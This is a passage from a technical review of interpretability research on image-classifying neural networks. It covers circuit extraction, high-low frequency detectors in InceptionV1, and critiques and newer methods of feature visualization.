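where $a(x,y)$ is the kernel's contribution at one of $N$ positions. They keep the kernels with the highest scores and set the others to zero. They don't retrain anything, so whatever still works was already present in the network.

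Hamblin and colleagues tried this on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and Inception. They also included a version of AlexNet that they had trained further to push many of its weights towards zero. For each neuron, they kept 13 different fractions of the relevant kernels, from 99% down to 0.1%, and correlated each reduced circuit's responses to 2,000 photographs with the original responses.

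Small circuits often preserved a neuron's responses, though some neurons' responses were preserved much better than others'. In the further-trained AlexNet, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of the kernels were removed. The neurons differed more when 20% of the kernels or fewer remained. Some kept their responses even with 0.1% of the kernels, while others lost them quickly. At 0.1%, about 81% of the circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the neuron.

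The most extreme example is neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Hamblin and colleagues kept 13 of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it, and its responses remained highly correlated with the original ones. The most important remaining path detects a magenta dot slightly right of centre, although the neuron's ordinary feature visualization suggests something much more complicated.

These results make it more believable that a short description can capture most of what a neuron does, but they don't show how complete the description of the curve circuit is. The neurons were a random sample rather than curve detectors, and the method selected their connections, whereas people selected those in the curve circuit. A circuit might also achieve a high correlation and still get many weak responses wrong, because a few strong responses can dominate the measure, and the doubts about 3b:379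 concern its weak responses.

Choosing kernels by the size of their weights worked less well than choosing them by the scores in every network. This doesn't necessarily count against the Circuits researchers' method, which was to start from one neuron and usually show the direct inputs with the largest weights. Hamblin and colleagues instead ranked all kernels with any path to the target, including many in early layers that mainly contribute to other neurons.

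Two further experiments are closer to the curve circuit. In one, Hamblin and colleagues showed drawn arcs to an AlexNet neuron that appears to detect concentric circles, and extracted the circuit behind its response to a single arc. That circuit responded to arcs of other sizes but not to arcs at other rotations. A second circuit, extracted for an arc at a different rotation, shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. So this neuron seems to combine separate detectors for arcs at different rotations, as the Circuits researchers say InceptionV1 does to detect circles.

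In the other experiment, Hamblin and colleagues studied a polysemantic neuron that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders. They could extract one circuit that kept the response to terriers but lost most of the response to cylinders, and another that did the reverse. The two circuits shared their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead split the images at random, both halves gave nearly the same circuit. The same procedure could test whether 3b:379 has a second function, by extracting one circuit from its strong responses to curves and another from its weak responses to images without an obvious curve, then checking whether the two differ.

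### Finding circuits automatically

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) re-examined the car circuit in InceptionV1 in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. Given pictures of a concept, their method scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying how active the earlier neuron is by how strongly a small change in it would affect the later one. It then selects a fixed number of high-scoring neurons per layer. Given 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and a limit of five neurons per layer, the method recovered all four neurons that the Circuits researchers had found by hand. It also found other neurons that respond to cars in each of the three layers.

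The hand-found circuit was therefore right about its four neurons but left out others with related functions. It is hard to tell how many it missed, because Rajaram and colleagues fixed in advance how many neurons their method would select from each layer. They name this rigidity as the method's main limitation.

They also tested the effect of removing a circuit. They trained InceptionV1 further on pictures that combine two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, using 20 combinations of ten objects, and then disabled the neurons selected for one object in the last three layers. When their method chose the neurons, accuracy fell sharply for the combinations that contained the object. For example, with the sports car circuit disabled, the network assigned a picture of a sports car and a loafer about equal probability of being any of the combinations with a loafer. Disabling neurons chosen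 by the size of their weights had hardly any effect, no more than disabling neurons chosen at random.

This is a serious warning about reading circuits from weights alone, because a large weight has no effect if its input neuron doesn't activate. It applies less directly to the curve detectors because the experiment concerns late layers and whole objects. The experiment also works by removing neurons, which tests whether the network needs them rather than whether they are enough to reproduce a particular neuron's response.

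Most newer studies are about which parts of a network are enough to produce a classification. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, look for the computations behind individual object categories. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding the connections that suffice for such decisions in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. But a circuit can be enough to recognize a category without reproducing the response of any one early neuron. Measuring how much of 3b:379's response its line and early curve inputs account for would require removing all its other inputs and comparing its responses to photographs before and after.

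## The case for high-low frequency detectors

Few people were surprised that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors, because neuroscientists had already reported such cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that the Circuits researchers had not expected. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side of their field of view and coarse texture on the other, and each responds most when the change from fine to coarse runs in a particular direction.

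### Spatial frequency and blur

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and those that repeat every 40 pixels have a frequency of 0.025. One can describe any image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Feathers, fur and printed text have a lot of high-frequency detail, while a clear sky or an evenly lit wall has almost none.

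Blur removes high frequencies and leaves low ones. If it mixes each pixel with its neighbours according to a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, a wave of frequency $f$ keeps this fraction of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, the 4-pixel stripes keep less than 1% of their contrast and practically vanish, but the 40-pixel stripes keep about 95%.

A camera lens can focus at only one distance. In a close-up of a hummingbird, the feathers are sharp and the leaves behind them are blurred, so the bird's outline has high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. This is true even where the bird and the leaves have the same colour and brightness and an ordinary edge detector would find little. *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) points out that the photographs used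 in classification contests often show sharp birds or insects against blurry backgrounds, which makes blur a good clue to where the object is. Blur is useful outside photography too. *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* (Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy, 2018) reports that vision scientists believe edge blur helps viewers separate objects and judge depth.

### Why an unexpected feature matters

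Researchers who look for curves in a network may find them partly because they are looking. They may also understand only the neurons that match ideas they already have, and overlook or misread the rest. Schubert and colleagues raised this second worry about their own approach, and presented the high-low frequency detectors as evidence that the approach can also make sense of less intuitive features. Olah and colleagues wrote that these neurons confused them at first but seemed simple in retrospect. They considered this a small success for the hope that networks can teach people new ways to think about the world.

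One such case shows that the method can find unexpected features, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many unfamiliar features the researchers failed to recognize.

The feature was also less new than the Circuits researchers thought. Entezari and Bair had described very similar neurons in the image network AlexNet in a preprint dated 26 December 2019, eleven weeks before *Zoom In* appeared. They called the neurons blur-contrast boundary units and connected them to a large body of research on boundaries that differ in texture rather than brightness, including work on cells in the visual cortex of cats. Schubert and colleagues don't cite the preprint, so the two groups may well have found the feature independently. Independent discovery would make the feature more credible, but "nobody had predicted it" is true of the Circuits researchers rather than of vision science as a whole.

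Entezari and Bair nearly missed these neurons as well. They were looking for neurons that respond best to blur, so they showed AlexNet 2,534 images of simple shapes at seven levels of blur. Seven of the 256 neurons in its second convolutional layer passed their strict test, but only one was a blur-contrast boundary unit. Then they looked at the photographs that most excited or suppressed each of the 256 neurons. By this admittedly subjective method, they counted 36 neurons that mainly detect such boundaries and another 16 that do so secondarily. Their explanation is that blurring a whole shape improves the match on the side where the neuron responds to blur but worsens it on the other side, so the response may not rise at all. This supports examining a layer neuron by neuron, as the Circuits researchers did, instead of testing it only for a property chosen in advance.

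### How the fifteen neurons respond

Schubert and colleagues started with feature visualizations. For all fifteen neurons, these show a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, with the direction of the change varying between neurons. When the researchers deliberately varied the visualizations of neuron 3a:136, every one kept this contrast. Other patterns appeared along the boundary, but the researchers thought these were probably outside the area that affects the neuron.

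The photographs that excite 3a:136 most include the latticework of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, each in focus against a blurry background. But the neuron also fires at an MP3 player where brushed metal meets the shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. A smooth surface next to a rough one is therefore enough without any blur, and the neuron does not need the edge of an object. The researchers concluded that these neurons are not simply boundary detectors.

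Schubert and colleagues then made artificial images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse one in the other. They rotated the images through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the effect of rotation did not depend on one choice of pattern. Each neuron responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees. A full circle is necessary because these neurons respond differently to fine texture on the left and fine texture on the right, whereas a plain line looks the same after half a turn.

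### Two groups of inputs

The researchers considered two ways the network might produce this sensitivity to direction. Neurons in the previous layer, conv2d2, might already detect oriented changes from fine to coarse texture, which mixed3a would only refine, much as early curve detectors feed larger ones. Or the conv2d2 neurons might detect fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, and the direction would come from where in the mixed3a neuron's window each of them excites or inhibits it.

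The weights favour the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with strong connections to 3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other detectors have the same kind of split at different angles. The researchers were surprised that the split is always between the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

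To check that these groups were more than an impression, they used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few patterns. Let $w_{ij}(u)$ be the weight from conv2d2 neuron $i$ to detector $j$ at place $u$ in the window. With two patterns, the approximation is

$$w_{ij}(u) \approx h_i\, p_j(u) + l_i\, q_j(u), \qquad h_i \ge 0,\quad l_i \ge 0$$

Here $h_i$ and $l_i$ measure how strongly neuron $i$ belongs to each of two groups, and $p_j(u)$ and $q_j(u)$ are maps of where each group excites or inhibits detector $j$. An algorithm searches for the values that bring the two sides as close as possible. The standard method allows no negative values, but Schubert and colleagues applied this restriction only to the group memberships, because the maps need negative values to represent inhibition.

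This reduces 25,920 weights to 654 numbers. The weights connect the 192 neurons in conv2d2 to the fifteen detectors through 3-by-3 windows (192 × 15 × 9). The 654 numbers are two lists of 192 memberships and two sets of 135 map values.

An invented detector with four inputs and only two places in its window shows how this works:

| Input neuron | Weight on the left | Weight on the right | Membership $h$ | Membership $l$ |
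|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture A | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine texture B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coarse texture A | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Coarse texture B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The map $p$ is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and $q$ is the opposite. If fine texture on the left gives both fine neurons an activation of 1 there, and coarse texture on the right gives both coarse neurons an activation of 1 there, the detector's sum is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. With the textures swapped, the sum is −6 and the ReLU outputs 0. If the same texture covers both sides, excitation and inhibition cancel out. A detector for the opposite direction would have the same memberships, but with $p$ and $q$ swapped.

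In the real network, the two maps are also nearly opposite in sign, so where the high-frequency group excites a detector, the low-frequency group inhibits it. Schubert and colleagues remark that the weights in each column resemble a Sobel filter, a standard edge-finding tool that subtracts the brightness on one side of a pixel from the brightness on the other. One can think of a high-low frequency detector as an edge detector that compares the fineness of texture instead of brightness.

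The researchers set the number of groups to two, so that number is not a finding. If one map is the other with its signs reversed, a method that allowed negative memberships could use one group, in which fine-texture neurons count positively and coarse-texture neurons negatively. The result to explain is that the two groups correspond to something as simple as fine and coarse texture.

Each group is spread across several neurons. The five largest memberships are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55 in the high-frequency group, and they range from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency group. So the feature that mixed3a uses from conv2d2 is a direction across several neurons, although the detectors themselves are single neurons.

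### Do the groups really follow frequency?

Feature visualizations of the two groups show a generic fine texture and a generic coarse one. The groups might still respond to particular textures rather than to frequency in general, so the researchers tested them on artificial images that each contained one texture, varying its frequency and rotation. Rotation had little effect on either group, and the high-frequency group responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency group to low ones. One would expect a little variation with orientation anyway, because the researchers built the textures from waves at right angles to each other, which don't look quite the same at every rotation.

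This is probably the best evidence in the article. The factorization used only weights, so nothing in the method guaranteed that its two groups would respond differently to frequency.

The test covers a limited range of frequencies, however. The longest waves were as long as the whole image, and the shortest were a tenth of that, or about 22 pixels on the usual 224-pixel image. This is much coarser than feathers or print. The photographs suggest that the neurons also respond to finer textures, but the photographs don't vary frequency in a controlled way.

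The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which the researchers suggest is why visualizations of the detectors show only those colours on the high-frequency side. This looks like a minor side effect, though they did not measure how much of a detector's response to photographs comes from colour.

"High-Low Frequency Detectors" also mentions exceptions to the two-group account and discusses one, neuron 181 of conv2d2. This neuron already detects a contrast between textures, with a spatial structure of its own. If it passed this on to detector 3a:70, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window. Instead they follow the pattern of the high-frequency group, perhaps with slightly more excitation overall. The researchers guess that neuron 181 responds more strongly to high frequencies, which would make it less of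 an exception than it first appears. They had not confirmed this, and a single connection is weak evidence about the others.

### How the next layer uses them

The high-low frequency detectors feed mainly into mixed3b neurons that detect the boundaries of objects, but also into neurons for bumps, lines, curves and textures. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size (L2 norm) of their weights from the detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries.

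Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining high-low frequency detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It responds about equally to detectors for fine texture on the left and on the right, as a boundary detector should, since an object can be on either side of a boundary. Several other boundary neurons also respond about equally to both.

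Negative weights are useful too. High-low frequency detectors at some angles inhibit neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries. Schubert and colleagues interpret this inhibition as a test of continuity, in which a change of texture within a region that should belong to one object counts against that object being there.

Eight out of twenty is a lot only if boundary detectors are rare in mixed3b, and the article doesn't give their overall share. The ranking also relies on weight size, which can mislead when the inputs seldom fire, as Rajaram and colleagues found for late layers. Still, the details of 3b:345 are more persuasive than the count, because a neuron that used these inputs for an unrelated purpose would be unlikely to treat the two directions alike. Disabling the fifteen detectors and measuring how the boundary neurons respond to photographs would test this directly, but the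 article doesn't include that experiment.

### Where the evidence is weaker than for curves

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed seven arguments for the curve detectors and wrote that all seven could, with some adjustment, be applied to high-low frequency detectors. Schubert and colleagues made versions of five. They did not rotate photographs to see whether different neurons respond in turn, or build a copy of the circuit with hand-set weights. A copy would be especially informative because the proposed circuit is so simple. If two groups and two maps are enough, a network that uses only those should behave much like the original.

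The largest gap in the evidence is a labelling study like the one Cammarata did for 3b:379. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of a high-low frequency detector's average activation comes from images that fit its name. The photographs in the article are the ones that excite 3a:136 most, so they don't show what makes it respond weakly, and 3a:136 is only one of the fifteen neurons. A second function that causes weak firing could easily have gone unnoticed.

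The artificial images also lack a control like the drawn angles in the curve tests. Useful controls would be two textures with the same frequency but different contrast, or a plain edge between two brightnesses. Without them, it is hard to say how specific the neurons are to frequency, though the circuit makes it likely that frequency matters most.

The account of the weights also depends on an approximation. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network takes the maximum over small areas, reduces 192 channels to 96, and applies a ReLU before the 3-by-3 window. The researchers ignored the maximum and the ReLU and multiplied the weights together. They repeated the factorization one layer back, on conv2d1, ignoring another ReLU. They called the result "not a great approximation of the model's behavior" but a reasonable guide to what would happen if an earlier neuron fired.

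Leaving out the ReLUs can be a serious problem for texture. Suppose a stripe detector's sum alternates between +1 and −1 as it moves across a striped area. Without a ReLU, these values cancel out and the total is the same as for a blank wall. With a ReLU, the negative values become zero and the total grows with the number of stripes. A network therefore needs non-linear steps to measure the amount of fine texture. The damage is probably limited, because signals have already passed through two ReLUs by the end of conv2d1. The test of the two groups with plain textures is also less affected, because it measures responses to images instead of inferring them from weights.

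The researchers suspected that the reduction in channels might make the two groups look cleaner, because its structure is similar to the factorization's. But 96 channels are far more than two, so the reduction doesn't force this result, and they report similar groups in other networks that lack it. They don't say how much of the original weights the two groups reproduce, which is a more basic omission. The approximation might capture nearly all of the 25,920 weights or leave a large remainder like the long tail in the curve circuit.

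No one appears to have published an independent re-analysis of these fifteen neurons or their circuit. Gorton re-examined the early layers of InceptionV1 in 2024 using sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that splits a layer's activity into many directions, but concentrated on curve detectors.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) come closest to an outside test in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They collected the 0.001% of ImageNet images that most excite the high-low frequency neurons, and trained a simple classifier to recognize them from the internal activity of another network, ResNet-18. Since these images might have only a boundary in common, they also trained classifiers to tell them apart from images that strongly excite boundary and curve neurons. This second set of classifiers was right about 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the layer.

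This supports the view that the neurons respond to something more specific than a boundary. But the test set had only 20 images, so the difference between 75% and 90% is three images. More importantly, Konz and colleagues used the neurons to choose the examples of "high-low frequency". If the neurons responded to something else, the classifier would have learned that instead and might have scored just as well. Testing whether the name fits would require people to label the images without knowing the activations, as Cammarata did for curves.

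## The case against relying on feature visualizations

Feature visualization was the first of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues listed for the curve detectors. They argued that it "establishes a causal link" between curves and firing. Visualizations were also the starting point for the high-low frequency detectors.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on feature visualizations. They agree that visualizations are useful, but object that one can look meaningful and still be a poor guide to how a neuron responds to photographs. Someone can alter a network so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures while its accuracy barely changes. Most people who train networks aren't trying to deceive anyone, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1 and worked out mathematically the most a visualization could reveal.

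### Do visualizations activate the same neurons as photographs?

The test used units in InceptionV1's last layer, each of which stands for one ImageNet category, so there is no dispute about what each unit is supposed to detect. Photographs of cats have things in common, such as paws, so they should activate some of the same neurons in earlier layers. If a visualization of the cat unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate those neurons too.

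Geirhos and colleagues compared pairs of images by all the activations each image caused in a layer. They used the Spearman correlation, which ranks each image's activations and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Since only ranks count, a visualization does not score badly merely because it activates the whole layer more strongly.

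They did this for three kinds of pairs: two photographs from the same category, two photographs from different categories, and a photograph with a visualization of its category. If the average correlations in a layer are $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$, the layer's score is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs from other categories do. In a hypothetical example, two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.20, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.21. The score is then (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

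InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years of computing. So they picked ten categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, and computed only a fraction of the comparisons.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of a category was only about as similar to photographs of that category as photographs of other categories were. It rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

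Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations score badly simply because they are unusual images, an objection raised by a reviewer. They used NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that are not among ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. So either unusualness is not the reason for the low scores, or visualizations are much more unusual for the network than photographs of unfamiliar objects. Either would be a problem for anyone using visualizations to understand how the network processes photographs.

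The low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying part of the result. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 neurons at 112 × 112 positions each, and the correlation compares them position by position. A photograph with a cat on the left and one with a cat on the right can therefore produce quite different activations in an edge detector. Geirhos and colleagues left a few layers out of the scores because the gap between same-category and different-category photographs was below 0.01. They also accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they object to the low scores in the middle layers, where neurons are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

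A more serious problem is that the test gives equal importance to every neuron in a layer, including those that have no effect on the unit in question. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives an example from another network, ResNet50. When a photograph excites a neuron that detects ears, one earlier channel responds strongly to the ears and another to the background, but only the first matters to the ear neuron. Photographs from different categories may share a background, such as grass or sky, that a visualization lacks. The visualization could therefore share the decisive cat parts with a cat photograph and still score near 0.

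Olah and colleagues value visualizations because they leave out what merely accompanies the cause of a unit's firing, so a fairer test would weight each activation by its effect on the target unit before comparing the images. The existing result shows that visualizations and photographs produce very different activity overall, but it is weaker evidence that the unit fires for different reasons.

Passing the test would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which all cows stand on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. The visualization would pass the test, and a person would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

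### What the extremes of a function reveal

A neuron is a function that takes an image $x$ and returns a number $f(x)$. Feature visualization searches for the image with the highest value, and can also be reversed to search for the lowest. For their proofs, Geirhos and colleagues assumed that both searches find the true extremes. A person who knows these two images and the neuron's value for each then tries to predict $f(x)$ for other images.

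Someone with no better way to predict a neuron's value can always guess the midpoint between its maximum and minimum, which is never off by more than half the range. If the values run from 0 to 1, the guess is 0.5 and the error is at most 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule for predicting a function's output from its two visualizations can guarantee an error of less than half the function's range, even if the person using the rule knows that the function is a trained neural network. For any rule and any pair of visualizations, some function with exactly those extremes makes the rule err by at least that much.

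A simple illustration uses a single input between 0 and 1 and compares these two functions:

$$f(x) = x^{0.01} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x^{100}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualizations are identical. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.99 and $g$ is almost 0 (about $8 \times 10^{-31}$). At $x = 0.99$, $g$ is still only 0.37. A prediction of the value at 0.5 based only on the extremes will be wrong by nearly 0.5 or more for at least one of the functions.

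Now suppose $x$ measures how closely a patch of a photograph resembles a neuron's visualization. A neuron like $f$ fires at nearly any patch with a trace of the pattern, while a neuron like $g$ fires only at near-perfect examples. Few people would say the two neurons detect the same thing, but they have the same visualization.

The proof uses a similar pair of functions made of straight line segments. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme points, then rises to the maximum. The other starts rising immediately and reaches the maximum by the halfway point. A neural network can reproduce both exactly, so the counterexamples are not far-fetched.

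Knowing more about the function helps only in a few cases:

| What one knows about the function | Can one reliably predict its value? | Can one reliably tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It never reverses direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It never curves downwards (convex) | No | No |
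| Its slope stays below a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result doesn't apply to affine functions of one input, because the minimum and maximum give two points and only one straight line passes through them. Two points aren't always enough to determine an affine function of two inputs. On the unit square, $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues found that one can recover a two-input affine function when its extremes lie at certain other corners, but they may not lie there.

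The case of limited slope is more relevant to real neurons. Suppose a function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and its slope never exceeds 1.2. At $x = 0.7$, its value must lie between 0.64 and 0.84, so it is closer to the maximum than to the minimum. If the slope can be as high as 2, the value at $x = 0.5$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so knowing the extremes doesn't narrow it down.

Networks that resist small malicious changes to their inputs tend to have lower limits of this kind. The curve detectors probably don't qualify, because their responses to drawn curves are fragile.

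These are worst-case results. For every neuron that a person interprets correctly from its visualization, there is a possible neuron with the same visualization that the person would misinterpret, but training may rarely produce such misleading neurons. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) provides some evidence of this. It found that people predict neurons' responses better than chance after seeing visualizations, though natural images help them more. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since their theorems allow a person's way of interpreting visualizations to happen to suit a particular neuron. They leave open how often this happens in trained networks, and say that an answer would require solving large problems in the theory of learning.

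Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory, that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started the optimization from photographs and measured how much its direction changed from step to step. Units for which the direction changed less in the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a Spearman correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and how well people did). The correlation was close to zero when they instead measured how straight the whole path was. They call these results very preliminary.

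### How much of this applies to the curve detectors?

The test on InceptionV1 used only visualizations of object categories, so it isn't evidence against the visualizations of curve detectors. Its low scores in the early and middle layers show that a picture optimized for a category activates early neurons in an unusual way. The curve detectors are in an early layer, but a picture optimized for one of them may not have the same effect.

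There is reason to expect feature visualization to work better on early neurons. Only a few layers lie between 3b:379 and the pixels, so the optimizer has fewer ways to excite it through strange combinations of features. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images, and reports that early layers give clear pictures even with a naive version of the method. It attributes this to the optimization passing through few layers. The pictures also resemble those from older image classifiers. However, a clear picture can still mislead, and Geirhos and colleagues did not measure clarity.

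No one appears to have published results from their test on visualizations of early-layer neurons. For 3b:379, one could compare three sets of image patches: photographs that excite it strongly, photographs that excite other curve detectors, and its own visualizations. The patches would have to be the size of its receptive field, with the curve in the same place, because the correlation depends on position. If the visualizations activated the line and early curve neurons in mixed3a in much the same way as the photographs that excite 3b:379, that would be good evidence that they excite it in the normal way. The attribution pictures already suggest which mixed3a neurons matter for photographs, but the Circuits researchers did not make this comparison with the visualizations.

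The theorems apply to someone who has only the extremes, but the Circuits researchers had more evidence. They varied the orientation and curvature of drawn curves and measured the neurons' responses between the extremes. In the example above, a single measurement at $x = 0.5$ is enough to distinguish $x^{0.01}$ from $x^{100}$. The researchers also looked at photographs from every level of activation of 3b:379. They examined the weights too, so the neuron was not a black box to them. Most of the evidence that these neurons respond to curves does not depend on the visualizations.

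The case for high-low frequency detectors depends more on visualizations than the case for curve detectors does, because fewer other kinds of evidence support it. The criticism is most damaging for the many early neurons that the Circuits researchers named after a few minutes with a visualization and some photographs that strongly excited the neuron. Adding the photographs that excite a neuron most doesn't fully solve the problem, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two functions can also share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. Researchers also need photographs that excite the neuron weakly or not at all.

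### What kind of cause a visualization shows

Olah and colleagues base their causal claim on the fact that the optimizer added everything in the picture to make the neuron fire more. This supports the claim that the picture makes the neuron fire, which anyone can check by showing it to the network, but not the claim that the same features make the neuron fire in photographs, which also depends on what photographs contain.

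Suppose a neuron fires at 10 for a curve and at 8 for a shiny rim, and rims are 100 times as common as curves. The visualization will probably show a curve, since curves activate the neuron most. But for every 10 units of activation from curves, there are 800 from rims, so rims account for almost 99% of what the neuron passes on. Someone who called it a curve detector because of its visualization would be right that curves make it fire but badly wrong about where most of its output comes from.

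The first statement still has some value. A visualization of 3b:379 that shows a curve and no clock is evidence that the neuron does not need the clocks found in the photographs that activate it most strongly. But the visualization isolates the cause of the activation less well than the drawn curves do. The rules that keep out fine noise also affect the image, so it isn't strictly true that everything in it is there because the neuron responds to it.

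Olah and colleagues do distinguish the two statements elsewhere. About a neuron that detects dog heads, they write that visualization shows what causes it to fire, while dataset examples test how it is used in practice and whether it reacts to something else. They consider the combination "already quite a strong argument". Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining the two, citing the Circuits researchers, but would use visualizations only to explore, not to confirm a hypothesis. They also warn that natural examples can be misleading too.

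The disagreement is mainly about how much a visualization adds once one has looked at the photographs. For the ten curve neurons, it adds a reason to suspect that they detect curves rather than clocks, which tests with drawn images then confirm. For a neuron that nobody has tested with controlled images, the visualization would also have to serve as confirmation, and the theorems are a good reason not to rely on it for that. The Circuits researchers do not appear to have published a reply, though Geirhos and colleagues thank Olah for discussions.

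### Newer ways of making the pictures

Most work since then has tried to make visualizations look more like photographs. Each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the standard procedure, when used on a vision transformer, gives much more strength to the high frequencies than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over natural images and lets the optimizer change only the phase. In symbols, it searches for the phases $\varphi$ that maximize

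$$f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

where $f$ is the response of the chosen unit, $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixels.

To test the MACO method, Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to make pictures of 500 ImageNet categories from one network and had six other networks classify them. When the pictures came from a ResNet, the other networks correctly classified 82% to 97% of those made with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the standard method. This suggests the MACO pictures contain features that other networks also use, rather than quirks of the original network.

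But a realistic image is not necessarily the one that activates a unit most. Without the random cropping and noise, the target unit's activation rose from about 5 to nearly 12, while the images became less natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues themselves caution that realistic pictures don't necessarily explain the network, and that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

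It is unclear how much MACO would help with InceptionV1's early neurons, because Fel, Boissin and colleagues did not see the excess of high frequencies in older networks such as VGG. For high-low frequency detectors, fixing the magnitudes might even hide some of what they respond to. The optimizer could still put fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, but it couldn't increase the total amount of either.

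VITAL goes further and stops maximizing the neuron's response altogether. For a neuron inside the network, Görgün and colleagues first find the 50 patches from different photographs that excite it most. They then optimize an image until the activations in earlier layers have roughly the same distribution as they do for those patches. To do this, they sort the values that a channel takes across the image, sort the values from the real patches, and reduce the difference between values of equal rank:

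$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(z_{(k)} - \bar z_{(k)}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $P$ values in the new image, and $\bar z_{(k)}$ is the average of the $k$-th smallest values in the real patches. The method also multiplies the activations by estimates of their relevance to the target neuron, so that the new image leaves out grass that merely appears behind an animal in the real patches.

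One comparison of 90 neurons inside ResNet50 measured how strongly each neuron responded to its visualizations and to the 50 photographs that excited it most. The results are given as the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the visualizations always produce the stronger response, 0 if the photographs always do, and 0.5 if neither has an advantage. The standard method scored 0.31, MACO 0.26, and VITAL 0.56. So the standard visualizations usually excited the neurons less than the best photographs did, even though they were optimized to excite them.

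This surprising result conflicts with Geirhos and colleagues' observation that visualizations usually cause much larger activations than photographs. The settings may explain part of the conflict, because Görgün and colleagues used the random cropping and noise from MACO instead of the standard method's usual, larger set of transformations. It is still worth checking that a visualization activates the neuron before drawing conclusions from it.

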